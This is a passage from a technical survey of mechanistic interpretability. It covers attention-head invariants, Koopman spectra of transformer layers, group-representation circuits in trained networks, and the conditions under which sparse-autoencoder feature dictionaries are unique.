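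We can also avoid a head's basis altogether. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, then M cancels from the product G = W_QᵀW_K. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses this product to measure how much a head can respond to position. RoPE replaces G with a matrix G(Δ) that depends on the distance Δ between the tokens. Bento's number ρ is the average of

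‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. Rotating or rescaling the residual stream doesn't change ρ either.

Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head performs induction, continuing a repeated pattern by copying what came next the first time. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. A negative correlation makes sense if induction heads match tokens by content and need little information about distance. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary for induction, but a correlation can't establish that, and in the largest model the ten strongest induction heads were spread over the lowest 30% of ρ values.

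Two changes alter ρ without affecting the model's behaviour. One, as Bento acknowledges, is adding the same number to all of a token's scores. The other is possible because most transformers multiply each coordinate by a learned factor after normalisation. We can move these factors into or out of W_Q and W_K, so ρ is well defined only once we decide where they belong.

### The Koopman spectrum of a layer

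An MLP is nonlinear, and its matrix of derivatives differs from point to point, so it has no single set of eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen get one by tracking functions of the hidden vector instead of the vector itself. For a layer F, the Koopman operator K maps a function ψ to the function ψ(F(x)), which gives the value of ψ after the layer. K is linear even if F isn't, because evaluating a sum of functions after the layer is the same as adding their values there.

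K acts on infinitely many functions, so we choose a finite list, called a dictionary. Suppose that a layer sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁, 0.8x₂ + x₁²), and that the dictionary contains x₁, x₂ and x₁². After the layer, these become 0.5x₁, 0.8x₂ + x₁² and 0.25x₁². Each result is a combination of the original three, so the dictionary's span is closed under the layer, and K acts on it as the matrix

A = [[0.5, 0, 0], [0, 0.8, 1], [0, 0, 0.25]],

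with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25.

When the span is closed and the functions are linearly independent, the coefficients in A are unique. If we replace the dictionary Ψ by TΨ, which has the same span, A becomes T A T⁻¹ and keeps its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues also stay the same under nonlinear changes of coordinates, provided the functions change to match. For example, a network that doubles x and one that squares y = eˣ both have the eigenvalue 2, with eigenfunction x in the first and log y in the second.

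In a transformer, what happens at one token also depends on other tokens. Dhor and Chen treat the attention output u as an outside input and fit

Ψ(next state) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu

by least squares to M recorded examples. They prove that the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks like M^(−1/2), apart from their order, so four times as much data halves the error. The proof first shows that averages over the sample approach the true averages at this rate. The fitted matrix Â then approaches A at the same rate, since it depends smoothly on those averages. Finally, a standard theorem says that each eigenvalue of Â lies within κ‖Â − A‖ of an eigenvalue of A. Here κ measures how close A's eigenvectors are to being linearly dependent, and it is 1 if they are orthogonal. Dhor and Chen also prove that no other method can improve on the exponent.

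The theorem excludes operators without a full set of eigenvectors, such as the one that counts a's. For these operators, an error of size δ in the matrix can move the eigenvalues by about √δ, which is why a small measurement error made the recovered counter oscillate.

### Tests on three language models

Dhor and Chen tested the method on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Their main dictionary consisted of 32 functions, some of them the activations' leading principal components and the rest random waves. Nobody knows the true A for these models, so they split the data into two halves, fitted A to each, and measured how fast the two sets of eigenvalues approached each other as M grew. The table gives the resulting exponent and two other measurements. The residual is the size of the fit's error relative to that of the values it predicts, and would be zero if the span were closed. The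 last column gives the distance between the eigenvalues of neighbouring layers, as a multiple of the distance between the eigenvalues fitted to the two halves of the data for one layer.

| Model | Exponent (theory: −0.5) | Residual | Distance between neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 | 0.301 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 | 0.177 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | 0.154 | 6.1 |

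Only Qwen matches the predicted exponent, and only for the largest eigenvalue error, the quantity in the theorem. For the median error, Qwen's exponent is −0.338. At GPT-2's rate, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, instead of the predicted 4 times. Heavy-tailed activations and correlations within documents don't explain the slow convergence. Dhor and Chen attribute it to having too little data for the theoretical rate to apply. GPT-2's exponent of −0.504 with a dictionary of only 8 functions supports this explanation. However, Qwen's exponents moved the other way as the dictionary grew.

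Dhor and Chen next tested whether the eigenvectors, which they call Koopman modes, correspond to parts of a known circuit. GPT-2 small can complete "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". They removed selected directions from layer 9 and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. Removing eight principal components eliminated 60% of the preference, while removing eight Koopman modes eliminated 25%. Removing random directions never eliminated more than 7%.

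Principal components are a principled baseline because the weights can absorb only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of the residual stream, and principal components transform along with these. The wider invariance of the Koopman eigenvalues therefore gave no advantage on this task. The selected modes were also unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the selection on new samples, the spaces spanned by the 16 most relevant modes had a median agreement of only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical.

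They use a theorem to explain why the two sets of directions differ. In the fitted linear system, the principal directions can all be eigenvectors of A only if A has orthogonal eigenvectors. Orthogonality depends on the basis, since any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors is diagonal in its own eigenbasis, where those eigenvectors are orthogonal. After whitening the dictionary, they measured κ between 38 and 495 for the three models, so the eigenvectors are far from orthogonal in those coordinates. This doesn't explain why principal components have the larger effect.

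The modes came closer to matching the performance of principal components on a different task, predicting the hidden state several layers later. On a scale where 0 is the best possible set of directions and 1 is a random set, the gap in favour of principal components fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, but never reversed.

### When the span or the layer changes

Dhor and Chen's theorem concerns a layer together with one chosen span, although they describe the spectrum as an intrinsic property of the model. In the example above, x₁ alone also has a closed span, with the single eigenvalue 0.5. Adding x₁³ to the original three functions gives another closed span, with the extra eigenvalue 0.125. No change of basis relates these spectra, because they have different numbers of eigenvalues. The constant function has a closed span for every network, and its eigenvalue is always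 1.

If the dictionary's span isn't closed, the fitted eigenvalues also depend on the data. Suppose a layer sends x to x³ and the dictionary contains only x. The best linear fit multiplies x by the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x². This factor is 0.6 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, but 2.4 for inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2. A researcher would report a shrinking mode in the first case and a growing one in the second, although the layer is the same. Comparing fits on two halves of a sample wouldn't reveal the problem, even with more data from the same distribution, because both fits would converge to the same wrong value. The residuals in the table show that none of the three models' dictionaries has a closed span.

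The choice of functions can reverse a conclusion about closure. Dhor and Chen compared their dictionary with 32 sparse autoencoder features, which are known to vary between training runs. The residual was typically about twice that of their own dictionary when they selected the features that were active most often, but about 0.7 times that of their dictionary when they selected those with the most variance.

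The span also changes from one network to another, because the principal components do. Dhor and Chen proposed that two models are distinct if their spectra differ by more than sampling error. As a check, they included three copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. Every pair of copies met this criterion at all three depths tested, and even the closest pair was 4.6 times as far apart as sampling error would explain. Dhor and Chen attribute this to the mismatch between dictionaries. But networks trained from different seeds may also compute different things, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner control would rotate one network's residual stream, adjust its weights to match, and repeat the whole analysis. Any difference beyond sampling error would then come from the method.

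Treating attention as an outside input is another choice that affects the result, because the model computes attention partly from the same hidden state. When Dhor and Chen first removed the part of u that the state predicts, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the sampling error. They consider this the framework's sharpest unresolved modelling question.

Residual vectors grow longer with depth. After Dhor and Chen added log‖x‖ to the dictionary, the largest growing eigenvalue was close to the growth in length per layer. In GPT-2, for example, the eigenvalue was 1.137 and the growth was 1.111. This seemed to connect the spectrum to something they could measure independently. But if every layer multiplies the length by g, then log‖x‖ increases by the constant log g, which corresponds to the eigenvalue 1. The function with eigenvalue g is ‖x‖ itself, so other functions in the dictionary may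 be responsible for the match.

Each layer has its own matrix, and the differences between neighbouring layers are well above sampling error. In GPT-2, a single matrix for all layers left a residual of 0.433, while separate matrices left 0.263. But the eigenvalues of separate layers don't determine what the layers do in sequence. The matrices [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 0]] both have 0 as their only eigenvalue, yet their product is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which leaves one direction unchanged. We can detect this from the trace of the product, which is 1. Using such traces for a transformer would require one dictionary whose span is closed under every layer involved.

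## Have composition operators been recovered from trained networks?

Researchers have recovered composition operators from small networks, mostly on tasks whose algebra they knew in advance. For example, if a network learns to multiply the elements of a finite group, we know which matrices could serve as its operators, so we can look for them in the network. In the best-studied cases, the learned operators compose as the task requires. But separately trained networks can solve the same task equally well using operators that aren't related by any change of basis.

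### Groups written as matrices

A group representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group and preserves products, so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). (This is different from a network's representation of an input.) It is faithful if different elements have different matrices. It is irreducible if the only subspaces invariant under all the matrices are zero and the whole space.

The group S₅ contains the 120 permutations of five objects, and ab means "apply b, then a". Each permutation has a 5 × 5 matrix whose trace is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. The other four dimensions carry an irreducible representation called the standard representation, in which every trace is smaller by one. S₅ also has a one-dimensional representation, the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number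 of swaps and −1 for the others. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives a second faithful four-dimensional representation.

For a finite group, a single change of basis turns ρ into ρ′ exactly when ρ(g) and ρ′(g) have the same trace for every g. Swapping two of five objects leaves three in place, so a swap has trace 3 − 1 = 2 in the standard representation and −2 in the version multiplied by the sign of the permutation. No change of basis therefore relates the two representations, although each assigns a different matrix to each of the 120 permutations.

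### A network that multiplies permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to output the product ab of two group elements a and b. The two inputs have separate embeddings, which feed one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The output layer then scores every possible answer c. They proposed that the network works in three steps.

1. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
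2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output layer scores each c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(abc⁻¹).

The right answer gets the highest score. In a suitable basis, all the matrices of a finite group are orthogonal, so no diagonal entry exceeds 1 and the trace of a d × d matrix is at most d. Only the identity matrix has trace d, and if ρ is faithful, ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity only when c = ab.

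In a network trained on S₅, the sign and standard representations together accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with an approximation built from these two representations lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings occupied only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices.

These embeddings have exact unary operators. For each g there is a matrix A_g with f(ga) = A_g f(a) for every a, and in a suitable basis A_g consists of four copies of ρ(g) and one copy of the sign of g. An embedding that gives each of the 120 permutations its own independent direction also has such operators, which just permute the basis vectors, so their existence alone is not a discovery. But it is surprising that 17 dimensions are enough and that multiplication maps this small space into itself, which it wouldn't do for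 most 17-dimensional embeddings.

Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer by changing the basis within the space of functions that the entries of ρ(ab) span. For the standard representation, the mean squared error was below 10⁻⁸. Such a fit succeeds whenever the neurons' activity has a component in all 16 dimensions of that space, whatever computation produced it. It shows that a linear map can extract ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, but not that the layer computes ρ(ab) by multiplying ρ(a) and ρ(b). The network does depend on the ρ(ab) component, which makes up only about 11% of the variance of the neurons concerned. Removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, whereas removing the components for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

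### The same neurons described by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the two inputs to a typical neuron each take only a few distinct values, and that these values depend on cosets. A subgroup H is a part of a group that is itself a group, and its cosets are the sets gH or Hg formed by multiplying all of H by one element g. For example, if H consists of the permutations that leave object 1 in place, the sets gH group permutations by where they send object 1.

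We can build a neuron of this kind from five numbers, v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). Let b(1) be the object to which b sends 1, and let a⁻¹(5) be the object that a sends to 5. The neuron computes

ReLU(v at a⁻¹(5) − v at b(1)).

The two terms cancel if and only if ab sends 1 to 5. If the neuron is active, then ab doesn't send 1 to 5, and the neuron lowers the score of every answer c that does. But the neuron is also inactive when the difference is negative, so an inactive neuron doesn't show that ab sends 1 to 5.

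The network makes up for this with more neurons. With one for each of the 25 pairs of objects, the score of an answer c is

−Σᵢ ReLU(v at a⁻¹(c(i)) − v at b(i)).

If c = ab, then a⁻¹(c(i)) = b(i) for every i, so the score is 0. For any other c, at least one difference is non-zero. The five differences sum to zero because both terms run through all five numbers. At least one difference is therefore positive, which makes the score negative. For instance, if a and b are the identity and c swaps objects 1 and 2, the differences are −2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and c scores −2.

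Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. When they removed every neuron whose values didn't concentrate on the cosets of any subgroup, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They consider this result evidence against the matrix account. The formula above explains the drop. When five differences sum to zero, their absolute values add up to twice the sum of their positive parts, so the change doubles every gap between the right answer and a wrong one. Doubling the gaps makes a loss this small fall to roughly its square or lower.

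### What the two accounts disagree about

The same neuron fits both descriptions. Its two terms are e₅ᵀP(a)v and vᵀP(b)e₁, where P(a) is the permutation matrix of a, and e₁ and e₅ are the first and fifth basis vectors. Each term is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

The scores don't distinguish between the accounts either. Stander and colleagues attribute them to a count of the cosets that ab and c have in common. For the cosets in this example, that count is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. This number equals the trace of P(abc⁻¹), which is exactly one more than the trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard representation.

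The accounts also agree about the unary operators. Replacing a with ga replaces P(a)v with P(g)P(a)v, however we describe the neurons. The accounts disagree about the binary step, in which the hidden layer combines the two inputs. Chughtai and colleagues say that the layer multiplies matrices, but Stander and colleagues found no evidence of this beyond the one-dimensional sign representation. In the 25-neuron example, the layer compares entries of two vectors, P(a)v and P(b)ᵀv, without needing the full matrices. Four such sets with different v's could fill the 16 dimensions that Chughtai and colleagues measured. The four sets would need 100 neurons, and their network had 119 for the standard representation.

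Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found this structure in trained networks and generalised it. They replace the five basis vectors with any finite set B of vectors that the matrices of an irreducible representation permute among themselves. For each pair b, b′ in B, some neuron responds to inputs x and y with

ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

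and contributes to answer z with weight −bᵀρ(z)b′. Here a is a fixed vector that all the pairs share, playing the part of v. They prove that a function on the group fits this pattern exactly when it is both a combination of the entries of one irreducible representation and constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Neither earlier observation implies the other. A function can be constant on cosets and still mix several irreducible representations, and the trace of the standard representation isn't constant on any cosets.

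To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. For each of 100 networks trained on S₅, a program built an idealised network that followed the formula exactly. The idealised scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so one run gives the right answer's margin over the others for all 14,400 input pairs. The program then bounded the difference between the real and idealised scores and counted the pairs for which that difference was too small to change the answer.

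This program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. For about half the networks it guaranteed 0%, although their true accuracy was near 100%. Many of those networks departed from the formula, because the value of *a* varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs were missing. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, since the coset account doesn't specify which values the neurons take. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a less pessimistic program might do better.

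Even a correct formula doesn't determine which representation a network will learn. In 50 runs on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found the sign and standard representations most often, the standard representation multiplied by the sign and two five-dimensional representations less often, and the six-dimensional representation never. Wu and colleagues explain this order by the size of the smallest set B for each representation. The smallest set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the standard representation multiplied by the sign has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons. If one run learns the first of these representations and another learns the second, their operators have different traces, so no change of basis relates them.

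### What perfect tracking implies

The networks described so far combine two elements once. *Relational Composition as Parallel Transport* (Sarkar, Mukherjee and Sato, 2026) studies models that apply their operators repeatedly. Each letter of a string represents a group element and has an orthogonal matrix, which multiplies the state when the model reads the letter. After each string, a readout must output the product of all the elements so far.

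The readout must have convex decision regions, meaning that if two states give the same answer, so does every point between them. Choosing the answer with the highest linear score meets this condition. Let d_min be the smallest dimension in which the group has a faithful representation by real matrices. The theorem is that a model needs at least d_min dimensions to be right on every string, and that if such a model has exactly d_min, its matrices are a faithful representation of the group. The proof is easiest to follow when the learned matrices generate a finite group.

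1. If two strings have the same matrix, they lead to the same state and therefore the same answer. Each learned matrix thus corresponds to one element of the target group, and this correspondence preserves products.
2. Let N be the set of matrices that correspond to the identity. Applying a member of N to a state never changes the answer, so all the states we get from one state in this way lie in the same region. By convexity, their average lies there too.
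3. This average belongs to the subspace S of vectors that every member of N leaves fixed. Matrices that correspond to the same group element act identically on S, so the target group acts on S. Averages for different elements lie in different regions, so different elements act differently. S therefore carries a faithful representation and has at least d_min dimensions.
4. If the whole space has only d_min dimensions, S is the whole space. Every member of N then leaves every vector fixed, so N contains only the identity matrix.

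Sarkar and colleagues average over a continuous family of states to extend the proof to matrices that generate an infinite group. Requiring the matrices to be orthogonal doesn't exclude any finite group, since every representation of a finite group is orthogonal in some basis.

The convexity condition is essential. Suppose the task is to report whether a string has even or odd length, and each letter applies the quarter-turn J to a state that starts at (1, 0). A readout that outputs "even" whenever the first coordinate is larger in absolute value than the second is correct for every string. But J² = −I, whereas a representation of the two-element group would need J² = I. The region for "even" is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but not their midpoint.

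### Two rotations for one group

The theorem guarantees a faithful representation, but not one that is unique up to a change of basis. Suppose two models count letters modulo 5 by rotating a vector that starts at (1, 0). One rotates it by 72 degrees for each letter, and the other by 144 degrees. Both vectors visit all five corners of the same regular pentagon before returning to the start, so dividing the plane into five equal wedges, one around each corner, gives a readout with convex regions. Both models give the correct count for every string and use two dimensions, the fewest possible.

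The trace of a rotation by θ is 2cos θ, which is 0.618 for 72 degrees and −1.618 for 144 degrees. Since a change of basis preserves the trace, no T turns one operator into the other. There is also no invertible matrix that maps each state in the first model to the state for the same count in the second, because it would have to preserve linear relations among the states. The states for counts 1 and 4 add up to 0.618 times the state for count 0 in the first model, but to −1.618 times that state in the second.

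The two models agree because the output is only a label. The readout can give the five corners any names, so the second model can visit them in a different order and still output the same labels. Numerical scores would let us tell the models apart. Suppose each model scores a count by the dot product of the current state and the state for that count. At count 0, the first model's runners-up are 1 and 4, each with a score of 0.309, but the second model's are 2 and 3. The uniqueness theorem for minimal linear systems uses this kind of numerical output. Training on labels doesn't favor either order of runners-up, and multiplying all the scores by a large number brings either model's loss close to zero.

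The number of alternatives depends on the group. Addition modulo 113, which Chughtai and colleagues also studied, has 56 faithful representations by rotations of the plane, and no change of basis relates any two of them. In three dimensions, the group A₅ (the 60 rotations of an icosahedron) has two faithful representations, and A₄ (the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron) has only one. A perfect model of A₄ at the smallest width therefore has operators that are unique up to a change of basis.

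### Tests at the smallest width

Sarkar and colleagues trained models on A₄ and on D₄, the eight symmetries of a square. They allowed only rotation matrices. Both groups need three dimensions to be represented faithfully this way, and D₄ also has only one such representation in three dimensions. They trained the models mainly on strings of up to ten letters, then included strings of up to 40 in the last stage. They counted a run as fitting if it was at least 99% accurate at length ten, and as generalising if it made no mistakes on 2,000 new strings at each tested length up to 1,000.

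Of the runs that fit, all 17 with three dimensions generalised, compared with 7 of the 18 with six. The theorem doesn't predict this difference, because it concerns models that are right on every string, and a model can fit short strings without being right on all strings. It does explain why extra width permits more solutions, since wider matrices can do things that a faithful representation doesn't.

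These counts exclude runs that never fit. Three D₄ runs with three dimensions stayed at 50% accuracy, the limit for operators that all commute. Such operators give the same result whatever the order of the letters, and for long random strings in D₄, the letter counts alone leave two equally likely answers.

Even the successful matrices were only close to a representation. Sarkar and colleagues therefore compared each step with a step of an exact model. Orthogonal matrices don't enlarge errors, so if each step adds at most ε to the distance between the two models' states, that distance is at most Lε after L steps. One A₄ run had ε = 0.0332, and its readout tolerated errors of up to 2.387, which guarantees correct answers for 71 letters. On a long random string, it made its first mistake after 7,253 letters. For the 12 models they checked this way, the guarantees ranged from 71 to 276 letters.

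### When the readout ignores signs

If a readout gives the same output for z and −z, a model can learn a double cover, a larger group with two matrices, R and −R, for each element of the target group. For example, the quarter-turn that tracks even and odd lengths has four states for two answers.

A double cover can need fewer dimensions than the group itself. The group C₃ × A₄ combines counting modulo 3 with the rotations of a tetrahedron. It has 36 elements and no faithful representation in fewer than five dimensions, but a double cover with 72 elements has one in four. Sarkar and colleagues trained models with several readouts. The attention readouts compare the state with one stored vector per answer, using the cosine of the angle between them. The sign-blind version squares this cosine.

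| Readout | Dimensions | Runs without error up to length 1,000 | Operators in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, sign-blind | 4 | 6 of 48 | Double cover |
| Attention, ordinary | 4 | 0 of 48 | None |
| Attention, ordinary | 5 | 13 of 36 | Faithful representation |
| Quadratic | 4 | 2 of 12 | Double cover |
| Linear | 4 | 0 of 12 | None |

An earlier version of the attention readouts had failed in every run, so the experimenters changed the scoring and doubled the training. Three of the six successes came from that exploratory stage. The other three came from 24 new seeds that the experimenters had announced before running them. These successes show that training can find the cover, though the success rate was low.

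The matrix for an element of order 2 in C₃ × A₄ squares to I in a faithful representation but to −I in the cover. No change of basis turns one into the other, because T(−I)T⁻¹ = −I. Two models with a quadratic readout came close to the cover even though they had five dimensions, enough for a faithful representation, and they left the fifth unused, so the difference isn't just a result of having too few dimensions.

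The cover can also mislead someone who trains a linear probe on the states. Sarkar and colleagues took the 72 states of a learned cover, adjusted them to be exact, and trained new readouts on them. The linear readout with the lowest cross-entropy loss gave all 36 answers equal probability in every state, because each answer's two states cancel out. A quadratic readout of the same states was right every time.

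### Relations that can't be undone

The theorem about faithful representations covers groups, but many relations have no inverse. Suppose we adopt the rule that a sibling of a sibling is a sibling. An operator A for "sibling" then has to satisfy A² = A. If A were invertible, multiplying both sides by A⁻¹ would give A = I, so "sibling of" would have no effect. Any operator other than I that follows the rule therefore has to map some distinct states to the same state, which no orthogonal matrix can do.

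Sarkar and colleagues tested models on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations, after converting the text into chains of relations. The models trained on chains of two or three relations and answered questions about chains of four to ten. A model with one unrestricted 32 × 32 matrix per relation averaged 84.8% accuracy, while a transformer averaged 43.6%. Requiring the matrices to be orthogonal reduced accuracy to 20.2%, although the model still fitted about 98% of its training examples.

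The result goes in the direction the algebra predicts, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Orthogonal matrices can't merge states, but they also can't stretch or shrink them, so either limit could explain the result. A comparison with matrices that are invertible but not orthogonal would separate these explanations. Another test would be whether the learned matrix for "sibling" satisfies A² ≈ A. Sarkar and colleagues say they haven't shown that the sibling rule is the cause. The rule also has exceptions, since a sibling's sibling can be oneself.

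Restricting the operators helped on a different task, StepGame, where the relations are steps such as "left of" and "above", which can all be undone. Replacing unrestricted matrices with rotations raised accuracy on longer chains from 73% to 82%.

### Operators that update beliefs

When a random process with hidden states generates a sequence, the best predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. This list of probabilities is its belief state, and each symbol has an operator that updates it.

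Suppose a hidden state is either A or B and never changes. State A produces the symbol 0 with probability 0.9, and B produces it with probability 0.3. The operator for 0 is the matrix diag(0.9, 0.3). It turns the belief (0.5, 0.5) into (0.45, 0.15). The sum of these numbers, 0.6, is the probability of seeing a 0, and dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.75, 0.25). A second 0 gives (0.9, 0.1). If we skip the divisions, we have a weighted automaton that outputs the probability of the whole string. The division makes the belief update nonlinear. It also removes the operator's scale, because diag(3, 1) produces the same sequence of beliefs. From the beliefs alone we can recover at most the ratio of the eigenvalues, and we need the symbol probabilities to recover their size.

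*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that trained transformers contain such beliefs. One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs after all possible strings form a fractal. The experimenters recorded the final residual stream for every input and found a two-dimensional linear projection of it that closely resembled this fractal. The match was closer when the model's loss was lower.

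The theorem on models with equal probabilities doesn't by itself explain this result, because it relates the final vector linearly to the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities, which are not linear functions of the belief. A linear fit to the belief is therefore additional evidence about the network. But over a narrow range of probabilities the logarithm is nearly linear, so a linear fit to the belief would be hard to distinguish from a linear fit to the logarithms.

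If the projection matches the belief after every string, the update operators describe how the projected vector changes from one symbol to the next. But these operators need not be steps in the network's computation, and the same is true of the relational operators of language models. The experiment doesn't test whether the network applies the update operators, because it compares only the positions of the points.

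Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one hidden state. The experimenters knew where the corners should be because they had built the process, but someone who sees only the symbols may be unable to identify them. If all the entries of the operators are positive, a slight change of basis that preserves the sum of every vector's coordinates gives another valid process with the same outputs but different hidden states. The fractal is then the same up to a linear map, but the corners are in different places relative to it.

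## Why can two feature dictionaries fit the same activations?

Two feature dictionaries can fit the same activations because a dictionary usually contains many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so there is more than one way to write most activations as a sum of those directions. Limiting each sum to a few directions can remove the ambiguity, but only under conditions that trained language models probably violate.

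Knowing an operator up to a change of basis doesn't help with this problem. Someone could know exactly how the matrices in a group network multiply and still have no reason to attach a meaning to any direction. To name individual features, an interpreter needs a list of directions that is unique apart from order and scale.

### Features as directions

Most work on features relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the strong version, every concept has a direction, and an activation h is approximately a sum Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is the feature's strength. In the weak version, only some concepts have directions.

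The weak version has considerable support. Linear probes can decode many concepts, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. But other studies have found representations that no single direction describes well, such as features that need several dimensions. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. The supporting evidence also doesn't show that the directions are unique, because a successful probe or edit shows only that one direction works.

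Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but many more nearly orthogonal ones. If few features are active at once, they interfere with each other only slightly. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when features don't outnumber neurons.

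### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features from recorded activations. It computes a code z with one entry for each dictionary element, then uses the code to reconstruct the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The function σ sets many entries of z to zero and keeps the rest positive. The original design uses ReLU and minimises

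‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where the second term penalises large codes. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

Training normally fixes every column of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns to compensate. Fixed lengths and positive codes also prevent a direction from being rescaled or flipped, so if the dictionary were otherwise unique, two SAEs could differ only in the order of their features.

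### Three directions in a plane

Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Suppose three feature directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, sum to zero, so d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. If codes can have negative entries, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) describe the same activation. One interpreter would report that the first two features are active, and another would report the third feature with a negative sign. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, 1) to a code leaves the activation unchanged, so infinitely many other codes describe it too.

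The sparsest code is (0, 0, −1). If codes can't have negative entries, as in an SAE, the possible codes are (1 + c, 1 + c, c) with c ≥ 0. Of these, only (1, 1, 0) contains a zero, and it also has the smallest sum. For this dictionary, sparsity and nonnegativity together therefore determine the code of every activation.

The activations don't determine the dictionary. The directions −d₁, −d₂ and −d₃ can also reconstruct every point in the plane using at most two elements and no negative coefficients. Suppose the network's real features are d₁, d₂ and d₃, and that they always occur in pairs of equal strength. The activation d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so its SAE penalty is 2 with the real dictionary but only 1 with the reversed one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the penalty is lower with the wrong one.

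If the real features always occur one at a time, the activations lie on three rays instead. The real dictionary is then the only three-element dictionary that can represent each activation with a single element.

### When sparse codes and dictionaries are unique

The classical condition for a unique code is that every set of 2k dictionary elements is linearly independent. Each activation then has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries. If two such codes give the same activation, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and reconstructs the zero vector, so by independence the difference must be zero. In the plane, no three vectors are independent, so k can be at most 1 if we allow negative entries.

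Checking every set of 2k elements is impractical for a large dictionary. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different elements. The condition holds whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

because the cosines within any set of 2k elements are then too small for the elements to be dependent. For the three vectors, μ = ½ and the test again allows only k = 1.

A dictionary itself is unique under stronger conditions. Suppose every activation is an exact combination of k elements, and the strengths vary freely whenever k elements occur together. Suppose also that a second dictionary fits the same activations with at most k elements each, and that any 2k elements of either dictionary are linearly independent.

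1. The activations that use a given set S of k elements fill a k-dimensional region. The second dictionary has finitely many sets of k elements, and their spans can cover this region only if one of them equals the span of S. (In the same way, finitely many lines can't cover a patch of a plane.)
2. Choose two sets in the first dictionary that share only dᵢ. By independence, their spans meet only in the line through dᵢ.
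3. By step 1, two sets in the second dictionary have these same spans. They must therefore share exactly one element, which lies on the line through dᵢ.

Repeating this for every i shows that the second dictionary contains every direction in the first, up to order and scale.

These conditions are hard to meet in practice. A common SAE for GPT-2 has 16,384 elements in 768 dimensions, with 64 active at a time. By the Welch bound, μ is at least 0.035 for any 16,384 directions in that space, so the coherence test can't guarantee unique codes for more than 14 active features. The condition on 2k elements could still hold, since 128 directions can be independent in 768 dimensions. But there are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets of 64 features, so a dataset is unlikely to contain the same set many times. The proof also assumes an exact fit, while SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately.

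Barez and colleagues describe one way to satisfy the coherence condition, which is to fine-tune the language model together with an SAE whose directions must be nearly orthogonal. But the resulting features describe the fine-tuned model, and the original model may have had different ones.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

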